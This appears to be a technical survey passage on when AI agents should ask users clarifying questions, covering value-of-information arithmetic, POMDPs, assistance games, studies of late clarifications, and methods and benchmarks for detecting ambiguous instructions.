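Reading the files before asking is better than asking at once, because it takes half a minute and commits the agent to nothing. Drawing the charts before asking adds no time if the agent's guess is right, because the task requires them anyway. If the guess is wrong, the agent needs 6 minutes to redo them, so asking at once would have been better.

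Waiting can save only the time lost to the question multiplied by the chance that the question becomes unnecessary, which is 1 minute here. The agent should wait only if the extra reading and expected rework would take less time than that. With a 30% chance of error, it could draw the charts first if redoing them took under 3 minutes and 20 seconds. If it can either read files or draw charts next, it should read first, ask if the files don't help, and only then start drawing. But if the user is about to leave for a meeting, the agent may have to ask before it has read anything.

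Some steps can't be undone, so they have no redo time. Suppose one of the two steps emails the charts to the company's board, and sending the wrong ones would be as bad as losing an hour. The expected loss from guessing is then 18 minutes, so a 2-minute question is well worth asking.

An agent can also make its own work easier to reverse. If it builds the charts so that the quarter is a single setting, redoing them might take 1 minute instead of 6. Waiting then takes 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 minutes, which is less than reading the files first. Saving a copy of a file before overwriting it also makes the work easier to reverse, as does drafting an email without sending it.

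Looking something up is less attractive if the source can mislead. Last year's report, for example, may use calendar quarters even though the company has since switched. Suppose the files seem to settle the matter half the time, but in one in ten of those cases they point to the wrong answer, and correcting the finished report takes 30 minutes. This adds an expected 0.5 × 0.1 × 30 = 1.5 minutes to reading first, bringing the total to 3 minutes, so the agent should ask after all.

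*CONTRA* (2026), a method for coding agents, generates many candidate questions and drops any that the requirements or the user's earlier answers already settle. It also checks whether programs written under different answers to the same question behave differently. If they don't, the agent has no reason to ask. This comparison applies the value of information without requiring probability estimates, but it only works when the agent can produce and test each version without much time or computation.

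### Asking as one action among others

Engineers model problems like the quarterly report as partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs. "Partially observable" means the agent can't see everything that matters. In the report example, it can see the files it has opened but not which quarters the user has in mind. "Markov" means what happens next depends only on the current situation and the agent's next action, not on how the situation arose.

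A POMDP lists the possible situations, the actions, and the penalty for each action in each situation. It also gives the probability that an action leads to each new situation and the probability of each observation the agent might then make. The agent assigns a probability to every situation and updates these probabilities, called its belief, after each observation. Asking is an action that carries a 2-minute penalty, changes nothing in the files and produces an answer. Reading a file also provides information without changing the files. Drawing a chart changes the files and may also reveal something.

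The lowest expected cost the agent can achieve from a belief b is

C(b) = minₐ [ c(b, a) + Σ P(o | b, a) · C(b′) ]

Here c(b, a) is the immediate loss from action a, in minutes, o is what the agent might observe, and b′ is its belief after observing it. Reading the files has an immediate loss of 0.5 minutes. Half the time, the agent then knows the answer and loses nothing more. The other half of the time, it is as unsure as before, and its best option is to ask, which loses another 2 minutes. The formula gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 minutes, as in the table.

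The one-question rule assumes the agent acts as soon as it hears the answer. C(b′) in the formula, however, covers everything the agent might do afterwards, including asking again, so the formula can account for a question that only becomes useful later.

As with sequences of questions, the drawback is the amount of computation. An agent with ten possible actions and three possible observations after each has 30 possibilities to consider for one step and more than 24 million for five. Real agents have far more than ten actions, so they must either look only a few steps ahead or follow a simpler rule, such as asking before the first step that would be hard to undo.

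### Questions that only help together

An agent that considers only one question at a time can completely miss the value of asking. Suppose it must decide whether to convert the figures in a report before sending it to Sam. The figures may be in euros or dollars, Sam may need either currency, and only the user knows these two facts. All four combinations are equally likely, and the agent should convert the figures only if the two currencies differ. Learning just one of the facts leaves the odds even, so neither question seems worth asking on its own, although the two answers together would settle the decision.

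If a wrong decision wastes 30 minutes, guessing wastes 15 minutes on average. Learning only that the figures are in euros doesn't reduce that loss, because Sam is still equally likely to need euros or dollars. Learning only which currency Sam needs doesn't help either. An agent that evaluates the questions one at a time therefore asks neither, even though asking both would take 4 minutes and save 15 on average.

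Choosing questions by information gain would avoid this problem, but it can also lead the agent to ask pointless questions, like the one about the identical copies of the report. The agent can instead evaluate questions in pairs, or ask directly about the decision: "Do the figures need converting for Sam?" Asking directly takes 2 minutes and settles the matter, provided the user has both facts in mind.

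An agent can also overvalue questions by evaluating them separately. "Which Sam?" and "Is this for a colleague or a client?" may each be worth 6 minutes, but once the agent has the answer to one, it gains nothing from asking the other.

Grouping questions can also save the user time. Suppose that, of the 2 minutes a question takes, the user spends 1.5 being interrupted and returning to work, and only 0.5 answering. Two questions then take 2.5 minutes in one message, or 4 minutes if the agent asks them separately. Asking separately takes less time on average only if the first answer is more than 75% likely to make the second question unnecessary. This is most plausible when the first answer could change the whole task, for example if the user might not want a report at all.

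### Learning the goal while acting

Users choose what to say and do with the agent in mind, but a POMDP can treat them as part of the environment, like a file the agent can consult. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game, now called an assistance game, in which a human and a robot receive the same reward but only the human knows what it depends on. The robot starts with a probability for each possible goal and updates these probabilities as it watches the human act. Both players benefit when the robot understands the goal, so the best strategies can include teaching and learning even though neither earns extra reward.

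In one of their examples, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the human and a staple 0.48. Someone working alone would make two paperclips. A robot that expects this behavior, and starts with no idea of the human's preferences, would infer a much stronger preference for paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, and the robot infers that they are nearly indifferent, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.04 on their own two items but gains 3.2 on the robot's.

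An agent can learn about a user's goal without asking if it interprets the user's behaviour as the user intends. For example, a user who relabels one chart with fiscal quarters probably wants fiscal quarters on all the charts.

Assistance games are hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that such a game can be converted into a POMDP with a single decision-maker, but they point out that the POMDP may still be very difficult to solve. Its number of hidden situations is the number of visible ones multiplied by the number of possible goals, and a report with 20 open details and ten options for each has 10²⁰ possible goals.

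*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a much larger game than earlier studies, which had fewer than 20 possible goals. In its version of Minecraft, an assistant that can't see the blueprint helps someone build one of over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. The paper relies on a result by Shah and colleagues (2020), who showed that finding the best assistant for a human with fixed habits amounts to solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

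An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error, placed mostly wrong blocks early in training, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even after the researchers adjusted the rewards and the training, it built only 7% of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues did better by separating prediction from action. Their system predicts the house and the human's next move, then simulates sequences of actions to choose its own. It built 27% of the house and reduced the number of blocks a simulated human had to place or break from 200 to 158. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, the system often removed the other misplaced blocks.

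This assistant can move and can place or break blocks, but it can't ask questions. Other assistance games allow communication, and neural networks trained on one of them learned on their own to seek information and answer questions (*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, 2024). In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for assistance games played repeatedly, but their assistant also learns only from what the human does.

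Laidlaw and colleagues suggest, as future work, training language models in the same way. Messages would be the actions, one model would play the user, and another would judge whether the task was completed. For today's agents, assistance games mainly provide a reason to combine watching, asking and acting, not a method for computing when to do each.

### What happens when the detail arrives late

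Gulati and colleagues measured how much an answer helps at different points in a task. They used 84 *LHAW* tasks with missing details, which *LHAW* sorts into goals, inputs, constraints and background context. They prevented the agents from asking and supplied the missing detail 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through, in messages such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." They also ran each task with the full instruction and with the detail missing throughout. The experiment included over 6,000 runs with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and with DeepSeek V3.2 on some tasks.

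| Tasks and missing detail | Full instruction | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tool tasks, goal | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| Short tool tasks, input | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| Code repair, goal | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| Code repair, input | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |
| Code repair, constraint | 81 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 56 |

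*Percentage of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded, from Gulati and colleagues.*

In the short tool tasks, a missing goal did the most damage when the agent learned it late. These tasks take 6 to 20 actions, so 10% of the way through means after the first or second action. By 30%, clarifying the goal had lost about three-quarters of its benefit. In one task, the user wanted CSV data for a spreadsheet, but all three models defaulted to JSON, a format for programs. When the correction came halfway through, two of them had to discard three to five actions. By 90%, all three had finished in the wrong format.

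In principle, agents had a better chance of recovering from a missing input, such as which database table to use, because they could look for it. In one task they listed the tables, examined the columns and eventually found the customer records. The paper concludes that inputs can wait until about halfway through a task, but its results table only weakly supports this. When the input arrived 30% or 50% of the way through, success in the short tasks was only three points higher than when it never arrived.

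Gulati and colleagues explain the decline with a bound. If C(t) is the share of the agent's actions up to time t that depend on the missing detail, an answer at time t is worth at most 1 − C(t) of what it was worth at the start, assuming the agent can't recover any of those actions. In code repair, a goal that arrived 90% of the way through still raised success from 46% to 71%, although the abstract claims that answers after the midpoint leave agents worse off than never asking. Late answers may have remained useful in these tasks because code is easier to change than most things.

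The repair results probably understate the effect of timing, because in some tasks, which took only one action, all five messages arrived at the same moment. The numbers are also noisy, since each row of the table covers only 18 to 31 combinations of task and model. On a third set of tasks, in a simulated office, agents rarely succeeded even with full instructions, so timing made little difference. A task counted as a success if any of three attempts worked, which overstates how well agents would do for a user, who normally gets one attempt.

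Rework grew with delay in all three sets. In the simulated office, the share of work done before the message that a fully informed agent would not have done rose from 0% when the message came at the 10% point to 21.7% when it came at the 90% point. In code repair, the average number of such actions rose from 0.7 to 10.4. These figures are upper limits because they include useful exploration.

The models didn't time their questions well on their own. In 300 separate office sessions where they could ask questions and the prompt warned that details might be missing, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through on average and Claude Sonnet 4.5 halfway through, which is late for a question about the goal. Both models are now several generations old, and newer ones may time their questions differently.

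Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) found in *When Users Change Their Mind* that late information can still help a great deal. They gave agents 165 web tasks and sent a message 60% of the way through that added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a detail. When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 91 tasks, compared with 22 when the message never came. Success rose for about ten actions after the message and then levelled off. On average the agent took one action fewer than without the message, though it generated slightly more text. The researchers designed the messages not to invalidate earlier progress, so the agents' earlier work was more like reading files than drawing the wrong charts.

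### Asking first, showing a plan or asking along the way

Developers have built all three approaches into products and research systems. OpenAI's Deep Research, which can spend many minutes browsing before it writes a report, asks clarifying questions before it starts. Asking first suits work the user won't be watching, and it catches misunderstandings of the goal before the agent builds on them.

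*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 100 software projects based on jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent questions a simulated client until it is ready to start, then writes the software without further contact. The study also compared this with letting agents ask throughout. For one model, 30 projects succeeded only when it asked everything first and 7 only when it could ask throughout. For another, the numbers were 29 and 3.

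This is surprising, because an agent that may ask at any time can still ask everything at the start. The agents presumably put off questions and then never asked them. The test was also designed for the setup that did better, in which the instructions tell agents to clarify essentials such as the program's inputs and outputs. The result is therefore better evidence that agents need to be told to ask early than that later questions do harm.

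An agent that asks all its questions before starting can't uncover requirements that nobody has thought of yet. Li and colleagues found that, in the original conversations between clients and freelancers, an average of 69.2% of the requirements missing from the client's first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation, and nearly a third came up later. The timestamps don't show when the freelancer started coding.

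Presenting a plan lets an agent state several assumptions at once, before it acts on any of them. Suppose a task has five open details and the agent has a 90% chance of guessing each correctly. With the earlier figures, asking about all five in one message takes 4 minutes. If reading a plan that states the guesses takes 2 minutes and correcting a wrong guess takes half a minute, the plan takes 2.25 minutes on average. But if the user overlooks one wrong guess in four, presenting the plan saves time only when an overlooked mistake wastes less than about 14 minutes.

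GitHub's Copilot Workspace lets programmers edit a plan before the agent writes code. Microsoft's Magentic-UI is a research prototype that browses the web, runs code and edits files. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) write in *Magentic-UI* that the system's lead agent first asks a question if it judges the request unclear, then writes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the steps or ask for changes, and nothing runs until they accept the plan.

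A plan can reveal a disagreement that no one would have thought to ask about. For example, if an agent plans to search Amazon for a Surface laptop charger, a user who knows that only Microsoft's own site sells the official one can correct that step. In a study with 12 people, participants often edited the plan to add personal preferences. Some found the steps wordy, and three complained that the agent hadn't incorporated their changes.

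But users can only correct what the plan includes. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compared what coding agents worked out before writing code with what they needed to know. Planning by Anthropic's Claude Code covered 79.7% of the expected points about where to make changes, 64.5% of those about how to make them, and 41.6% of those about constraints and checks. OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenCode covered fewer of the points about where to make changes, and their coverage declined in the same order. A user who approves such a plan may confirm that it changes the right file without noticing that it leaves out a constraint.

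Magentic-UI also lets the agent ask during the task. It treats the user as a member of a team of agents, and instructs the lead agent to try the other members first. A separate check asks for the user's approval before risky actions. Developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires approval, scrolling never does, and a language model decides uncertain cases such as clicking a button. In the study, six participants thought approval was unnecessary for adding an item to a shopping cart, while several wanted it for payments.

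Mozannar and colleagues tested the whole system on 162 research questions, with a language model simulating the user. When the simulated user had access to a human-written solution plan, success rose from 30.3% to 51.9%, although the agent asked for help during only 10% of tasks. The agent's questions can't explain all of the gain, because the simulated user also commented on the plan at the start and supplied the final answer in the 18% of tasks where the agent had none.

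People in the study wanted more clarifying questions when a request was vague, and two preferred to receive several at once. They also changed their plans as they saw results, so a single round of questions at the start would not have been enough. The rule of trying everything else before asking keeps interruptions rare, but an agent won't ask about an assumption it doesn't notice it has made. For example, when one participant asked for the price of aquarium passes, Magentic-UI assumed that they lived outside Washington State and went on with its calculation.

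## How an agent can tell that an instruction is unclear

In the calculations so far, the agent started with an 80% chance that the user meant Sam Lee. A real agent has to estimate that probability itself, and it first has to notice that "Sam" could mean someone else, or it will never consider asking.

### What the user means, what is true and what the agent can do

An agent about to send the report may not know which Sam the user means. It may know the user means Lee but not which of Lee's two email addresses still works. Or it may know where to send the report but not whether it can convert the spreadsheet to a PDF without breaking the tables.

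The agent can look up the address in a staff directory and open the PDF to inspect the tables. If it can't do the conversion, it should tell the user, but asking what they want won't help. Only the user knows for certain which Sam they mean. Old emails may make one Sam so likely that a question isn't worth the interruption. If they don't, the agent has to ask, because neither more searching nor a more capable model can determine which one the user means.

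Statisticians usually distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks as a model learns more, from aleatoric uncertainty, which lies in the data and remains however good the model is. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position* that this division breaks down for agents that talk to users. An agent that has to act on the Sam instruction as written can't reduce its doubt about the recipient, but an agent that can ask the user can. Researchers disagree about how to apply the terms even in simple cases. For example, a learner might have concluded that a coin always lands heads or always lands tails, without knowing which. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum under one definition, because the two remaining theories contradict each other, but close to zero under another, because only two theories remain.

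Kirchhof and colleagues propose treating underspecification as a separate source of uncertainty. A user may leave the task unclear or omit context, for example by asking when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country. Training a model on more facts can't supply what the user left out. They add that users can usually explain what task they have in mind but may not know the missing context. Someone who wants the report "in the format the client's system accepts" may not know which format that is, so the agent would do better to look it up.

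*Designing for Doubt* (2026) gives agents a more mechanical way to sort their doubts. If a tool call lacks a required field, the agent should ask the user for that field by name. If a web page hasn't loaded or a tool returns an unclear response, the agent has failed to verify something about the world. If the next step would commit the user to something they haven't approved, the agent needs permission. Software can easily detect an empty field, but the Sam email might not have one, because an agent that thinks only of Lee will fill in his address.

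### Sampling several readings

Many detection methods have a model interpret the same request several times, then measure how much the interpretations vary. Language models choose their words partly at random, so repeated attempts can produce different readings.

For the Sam instruction, the agent might generate ten readings and then group those that lead to the same action. "Email Lee" and "send it to Sam in accounts" belong together if Lee is the Sam in accounts. Suppose seven readings send the report to Lee, two send it to Ortiz and one sends it to both. The agent measures the spread as entropy:

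H = −Σ p ln p = 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.1 × 2.30 ≈ 0.80 nats

The score is an entropy measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). It would be 0 if all ten readings agreed and about 1.1 if they split almost equally between three actions. Grouping readings by action matters because ten wordings of "email Lee" would otherwise score 2.30, the maximum, even though they all lead to the same email.

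Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Clarify When Necessary*, introduce Intent-Sim, which samples the user's possible replies to a clarifying question. A model generates the question and then answers it ten times as if it were the user. A smaller model groups the replies by meaning, and the entropy of the groups is the score for how unclear the request is. For example, when someone asks how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has, the clarifying question is whether they mean awards won or nominations. In the paper's example, 80% of the replies are for awards won and 20% are for nominations, which gives an entropy of 0.50 nats.

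The score is meant to predict whether the user's answer to a clarifying question would improve the model's output, which is a harder test than whether a request is ambiguous. "She's from Boston" could refer to Boston, Georgia, but it almost never does, so asking would be pointless. A clarification also doesn't help if the model still lacks the knowledge to respond correctly.

Zhang and Choi tested Intent-Sim on factual questions, English-to-French translation, and judging whether one sentence follows from another, using GPT-3 and two Llama 2 models. The system could ask about the 10% of cases with the highest scores. Choosing cases at random would give 10% of the benefit of asking every time, while Intent-Sim gave between 6% and 24%, depending on the task and model. It doubled the gain from random selection in only one of the six combinations, although the abstract presents this as the overall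 result.

Researchers often summarise such scores with AUROC, which here is the chance that a case in which asking would help gets a higher score than one in which it wouldn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Intent-Sim's values ranged from 0.50 to 0.63. Simply measuring the spread of GPT-3's answers worked about as well as Intent-Sim on factual questions.

The grouping step can also hide an ambiguity. Intent-Sim puts two replies in the same group if either implies the other, and merges any groups linked this way. "Sam Lee" and "Sam Ortiz" both imply "someone called Sam", so a single vague reply could merge all ten replies into one group and reduce the score to zero.

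### Separating ambiguity from ignorance

If an agent's answers vary, the request may be ambiguous, or the agent may not know enough. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, separate the two by clarifying the request before answering it. One model writes several possible clarifications, such as "Sam means Sam Lee", and another answers each clarified version ten times. Differences between the versions point to ambiguity. If the answers to a single version still vary, the model probably lacks knowledge. In symbols,

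H(Y) = I(Y; C) + Σ p(c) H(Y | c)

Here H(Y) is the entropy of all the answers together, and the last term is the average entropy that remains after a clarification c. Their difference, I(Y; C), is the part of the entropy due to ambiguity.

Suppose the user is equally likely to mean Sam Lee or Sam Ortiz. The agent knows Lee's address but has two for Ortiz and can't tell which is current. Its emails go to Lee half the time and to each of Ortiz's addresses a quarter of the time, for a total entropy of 1.04 nats. Once the agent knows which Sam the user means, the remaining entropy is zero for Lee and 0.69 nats for Ortiz, an average of 0.35. The other 0.69 nats come from the ambiguous name. The agent should ask which Sam the user means and, if the answer is Ortiz, look up his current address.

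Hou and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3.5 on 200 questions from AmbigQA, a set of Google queries that people have labelled as ambiguous or clear. They also ran the test on AmbigInst, a set of instructions they generated. Here, AUROC measures how well a score separates ambiguous requests from clear ones.

| Method | AmbigQA | AmbigInst |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model how likely the request is to be ambiguous | 0.55 | 0.58 |
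| Measure the spread of its answers | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Clarify first, with generated clarifications | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Clarify first, with the datasets' own clarifications | 0.90 | 0.97 |

*AUROC for detecting ambiguous requests, from Hou and colleagues.*

The AmbigQA comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the stronger GPT-4 wrote the clarifications with 16 similar examples to copy from. When a small Llama model trained for the purpose wrote them, the score was 0.67, still well above the other methods' scores. The last row suggests that most of the difficulty is in thinking of the possible readings, since even an old model can measure whether they matter once it has the right ones.

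*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) omits the answers and measures only how much the possible clarifications vary. Its best version had an average AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.61 for the best method that also generates answers. Omitting the answers reduces computation, but an agent that never works out the actions can't tell whether the choice between readings matters, so it would treat two identical copies of the report as a real ambiguity. The modest scores show that three more years of research have not made this kind of detection reliable.

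Drawing only a few samples is part of the cause. Zhang and Choi drew ten at a temperature of 0.5, as did Hou and colleagues. A model is more likely to pick its leading choice at this temperature than at a temperature of 1. If the choice comes down to one word, probabilities of 80% for "Lee" and 20% for "Ortiz" become 94% and 6%. All ten samples would then be "Lee" 55% of the time, compared with 11% at a temperature of 1. Scores from ten samples are also coarse, because ten readings can form only 42 different combinations of group sizes.

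More samples won't help if the address-book search returned only Lee.

### Turning scores into probabilities

Even if Lee is the recipient in seven of ten samples, the chance that the user means Lee may not be 70%. An agent's probabilities are calibrated if the readings it gives a 70% chance are right 70% of the time. Developers can check this on past tasks where they know what the user wanted. For the Sam email, the cases where all ten samples agree matter most. If these unanimous readings are wrong 10% of the time, the error rate is above the 7% threshold from the earlier example, so the agent should still confirm the recipient.

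*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system for robots that receive instructions such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter. KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from past tasks so that errors stay below a chosen rate.

A language model first writes four possible actions, labelled A to D, and the system adds option E for anything not listed. The model then chooses a letter, and the system records the probability the model assigns to each letter. Using letters avoids comparing the probabilities of whole sentences, which fall as sentences get longer.

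To set the threshold, the developers collect a few hundred calibration tasks, label the right action in each, and record the probability the model gave it. Ren and colleagues used 400 tasks and, in one experiment, allowed an error rate of 15%. The basic method then takes the 60th lowest of the 400 probabilities as the threshold. If this is 0.25, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.25 on a new task. When the options have probabilities of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, two remain, so the robot asks the person to choose. When they have 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, only one remains, so the robot acts.

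The robot discards the right action for a new task only if that action's probability is among the lowest 60 when ranked with the probabilities of the right actions in the 400 calibration tasks. If the new task comes from the same source as the other 400, its right action is equally likely to fall at any of the 401 positions, so the chance of discarding it is 60/401, or just under 15%. An unlucky set of calibration tasks could still make the threshold too high, so Ren and colleagues adjust the calculation to meet the target for 99% of possible sets.

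This works even if the model's probabilities are poor, although the robot then has to ask more often. In simulated kitchen tasks with a target success rate of 85%, KnowNo chose the right plan 86% of the time with a version of Google's PaLM 2 and asked for help in 67% of tasks. With GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the letters D and E, it chose the right plan 87% of the time but asked for help in 86% of tasks.

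For tasks with several steps, setting the threshold separately at each step would let errors accumulate. A robot that is right 85% of the time at each of five independent steps would get all five right only 44% of the time. KnowNo therefore calibrates on whole sequences and scores each one by the lowest probability that the model gave to any right step, so a sequence with probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7 scores 0.4. In a food-sorting task with a target of 75%, a real robot using KnowNo planned correctly in 76% of trials and asked for help at 58% of steps. A simpler method had to ask at 72% of steps to plan equally well. Without help, the robot planned correctly in only 41% of trials.

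### What the guarantee covers

KnowNo's guarantee applies to the average across tasks, so errors can be concentrated in one kind of task. Suppose 90% of an agent's emails go to colleagues and 10% to clients. If the agent got 5% of the colleague emails and all of the client emails wrong, its overall error rate would be 14.5%, which still meets a 15% target. Like the confidence thresholds discussed earlier, KnowNo's threshold doesn't account for how much harm a mistake would do.

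New tasks must also resemble the calibration tasks. An agent calibrated at a company where everyone has a different first name may have far too high a threshold for a company with two people named Sam. Labelling 400 simple tasks took Ren and colleagues only about an hour and a half, so a developer can recalibrate for a narrow job such as sorting food. A general office assistant is harder to recalibrate because nobody has a representative sample of what its users will ask.

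The guarantee also assumes that people choose correctly when the robot asks, that the text given to the model describes the scene accurately, and that the robot can carry out its plan. In the kitchen experiments, a real robot planned correctly 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks. It asked for help in about two-thirds of the tasks, so a person who answered wrongly 10% of the time could have lowered the rate of correct plans by up to 7 percentage points.

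### Asking the model whether the request is clear

Asking the model directly whether a question is ambiguous is much simpler than sampling or calibration. *CLAM* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2022) shows a model a few questions labelled as ambiguous or clear, then a new question followed by "This question is ambiguous:". It uses the probability that the next word is "True" as an ambiguity score. If the score is high enough, a second prompt makes the model write a clarifying question.

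To test this, Kuhn and colleagues took 200 trivia questions and removed a key detail from each. For example, "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" became "Where in England was she born?" A language model played the user, with access to the original question. The score for a correct answer fell by a fifth if the system had asked for clarification when the question was already clear. An early OpenAI model scored 34% by default, 48% when it always asked for clarification and 54% with CLAM. Without the penalty, always asking scored almost as well as CLAM, so CLAM's main advantage was that it skipped needless questions.

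Telling the model to ask for clarification when a question was ambiguous raised its score to only 37.5%. The model could evidently detect ambiguity when asked to classify a question, but it rarely acted on this in conversation.

The trivia questions were unusually easy to classify, since nobody can say where "she" was born without knowing who she is. Hou and colleagues got results close to chance when they asked GPT-3.5 about AmbigQA, where a question may look clear until someone reads several Wikipedia pages. The Sam instruction is more like the AmbigQA questions, since it looks clear until the agent finds two Sams in the address book. An agent should therefore look around before judging whether a request is clear, and judge again when it finds something new.

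Finding more information can also make a model too confident. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, asked ten models, none newer than GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, to classify 1,000 AmbigQA questions as clear or ambiguous. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made most models better at recognising clear questions, but no better at recognising ambiguous ones, and some got worse. Su and Cardie suggest that the models took the passages as a sign that the question was answerable. Similarly, an agent that finds Lee's full contact details may become more confident about the recipient, although the details don't show which Sam the user meant.

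Most of the models correctly labelled 60 to 80% of the ambiguous questions but did noticeably worse on the clear ones. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, recognising about 90% of the clear questions and at most 27% of the ambiguous ones. When most instructions are clear, false alarms can far outnumber correct flags. Suppose one instruction in ten is unclear, and a model flags 70% of the unclear instructions and 50% of the clear ones. Out of 100 instructions, it will flag 7 unclear ones and 45 clear ones.

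Newer models are good at identifying ambiguities when they are told that some exist. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) planted three types of ambiguity in each of several business problems and asked models to name them. About 88% of the types GPT-5.1 named were correct, as were about 92% of those Claude 4.5 Sonnet named. However, the prompt listed the possible types and told the models to find exactly three, so the results don't show how often these models would call a clear request ambiguous, or notice an ambiguity without being told to look for one.

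A direct question also doesn't let a developer choose an error rate. Ren and colleagues tested a robot whose model wrote "Certain" or "Uncertain" before acting. It compared well with KnowNo at some levels of success, but developers couldn't adjust how cautious it was. CLAM's probability of "True" is more useful here because a developer can calibrate it or move the threshold.

### Signals inside the model

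A model may carry information about ambiguity that doesn't appear in its answers. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) looks for this information by recording a model's neuron activity on ambiguous and clear questions. A linear probe, a simple classifier that adds up weighted activity, learns to tell the two apart and identifies the few neurons that matter most. The study then changes the activity of those neurons to see whether the model responds differently, because a probe can find information that the model never uses.

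*FinInteract* (2026), a test of ambiguous financial questions, compares a model's internal activity on an ambiguous question with its activity on the same question plus the missing context. In four open Qwen models, the average difference gives a direction in the internal activity that separates ambiguous questions from clarified ones. In the two larger models, probes (classifiers trained on internal activity) could also identify the type of ambiguity. They could do so even in versions without instruction training, so instruction training can't be the only source of the signal.

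The paper acknowledges that the direction may partly reflect the clarified question's greater length and added words. Researchers could test this by adding irrelevant text of the same length instead of the clarification. If the score changed just as much, the signal would have little to do with ambiguity. Even a reliable signal would be available only to people with access to the model's internals, which most developers who build agents on commercial models lack.

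### Recognising a gap without asking about it

Su and Cardie also gave their models the same 1,000 questions to answer in the usual way. Typically, more than 95% of responses contained an answer. Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Adding Wikipedia passages made clarifying questions even rarer.

These figures probably exaggerate how well the models recognize ambiguity. A model that labels most ambiguous questions correctly but also labels many clear ones as ambiguous may just tend to give that label. Answering directly can also be reasonable when one reading is much more common than the others. Still, the models handled the questions very differently when classifying them than when answering them, so a developer can't assume that an agent will use an ability it shows in a separate test.

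*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Park et al., 2026) points out that most research on uncertainty still uses single questions. Agents also have to deal with tools and with doubts that change as they work. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) shows why this can matter. In one experiment, researchers replaced the task description with "xxxx" partway through a task but left the record of earlier actions and results. The agents could write out their analysis and then either act or ask a question. Some noted that the task description was missing and then acted anyway. They seem to have followed the pattern of their earlier actions without needing to know the purpose of those actions.

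*AgentAbstain* includes a less artificial case, in which an instruction breaks off ungrammatically where a necessary detail should be. The model carried on without mentioning the gap. In another case, Claude Opus made the opposite mistake by asking for a customer's account number when it needed only the order number, which it already had.

Detection also depends heavily on what is missing. *Ambig-DS* (2026) gives data-science agents tasks that leave either the prediction target or the measure of success unclear. Under a setting the paper calls conservative, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked for clarification for 94% of the tasks with an unclear target and none of the fully specified ones. Under the same setting, GPT-5.4 did so for none of the tasks with an unclear measure of success, and Claude Haiku 4.5 for 5%. When agents did ask, at most 8% of their questions were about the wrong topic. The results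 don't show whether GPT-5.4 failed to notice the missing measure or noticed it and chose a default. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same model to classify the same tasks as clear or unclear.

Computer-use agents often ask questions that don't address a missing requirement. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked questions in more than 5% of cases on the information tasks, where most of the missing details occur. Of the 609 questions asked across all models, 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, 53% were about one the user had already stated, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. Some of the questions about stated requirements were probably useful confirmations, because agents asked far more often when the user wanted to review an action first. Even so, the number of questions would overstate how many missing requirements the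 agents had noticed.

A good test has to include clear instructions as well as unclear ones. Agents trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of the unclear instructions in one such test and made the right choice on 84% of all instructions. According to the paper, methods with similar rates of asking about unclear instructions can still differ substantially in overall accuracy.

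Kirchhof and colleagues warned in 2025 that a model might ask a question only because people often ask it in similar conversations, even when the model already has the answer. This would explain the request for an account number, and perhaps some of the questions about requirements that users had already stated. To avoid this, an agent can try to answer each question from the conversation before asking it, as *CONTRA* does when it drops questions that the requirements already answer.

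## Tests with missing information, and how agents do on them

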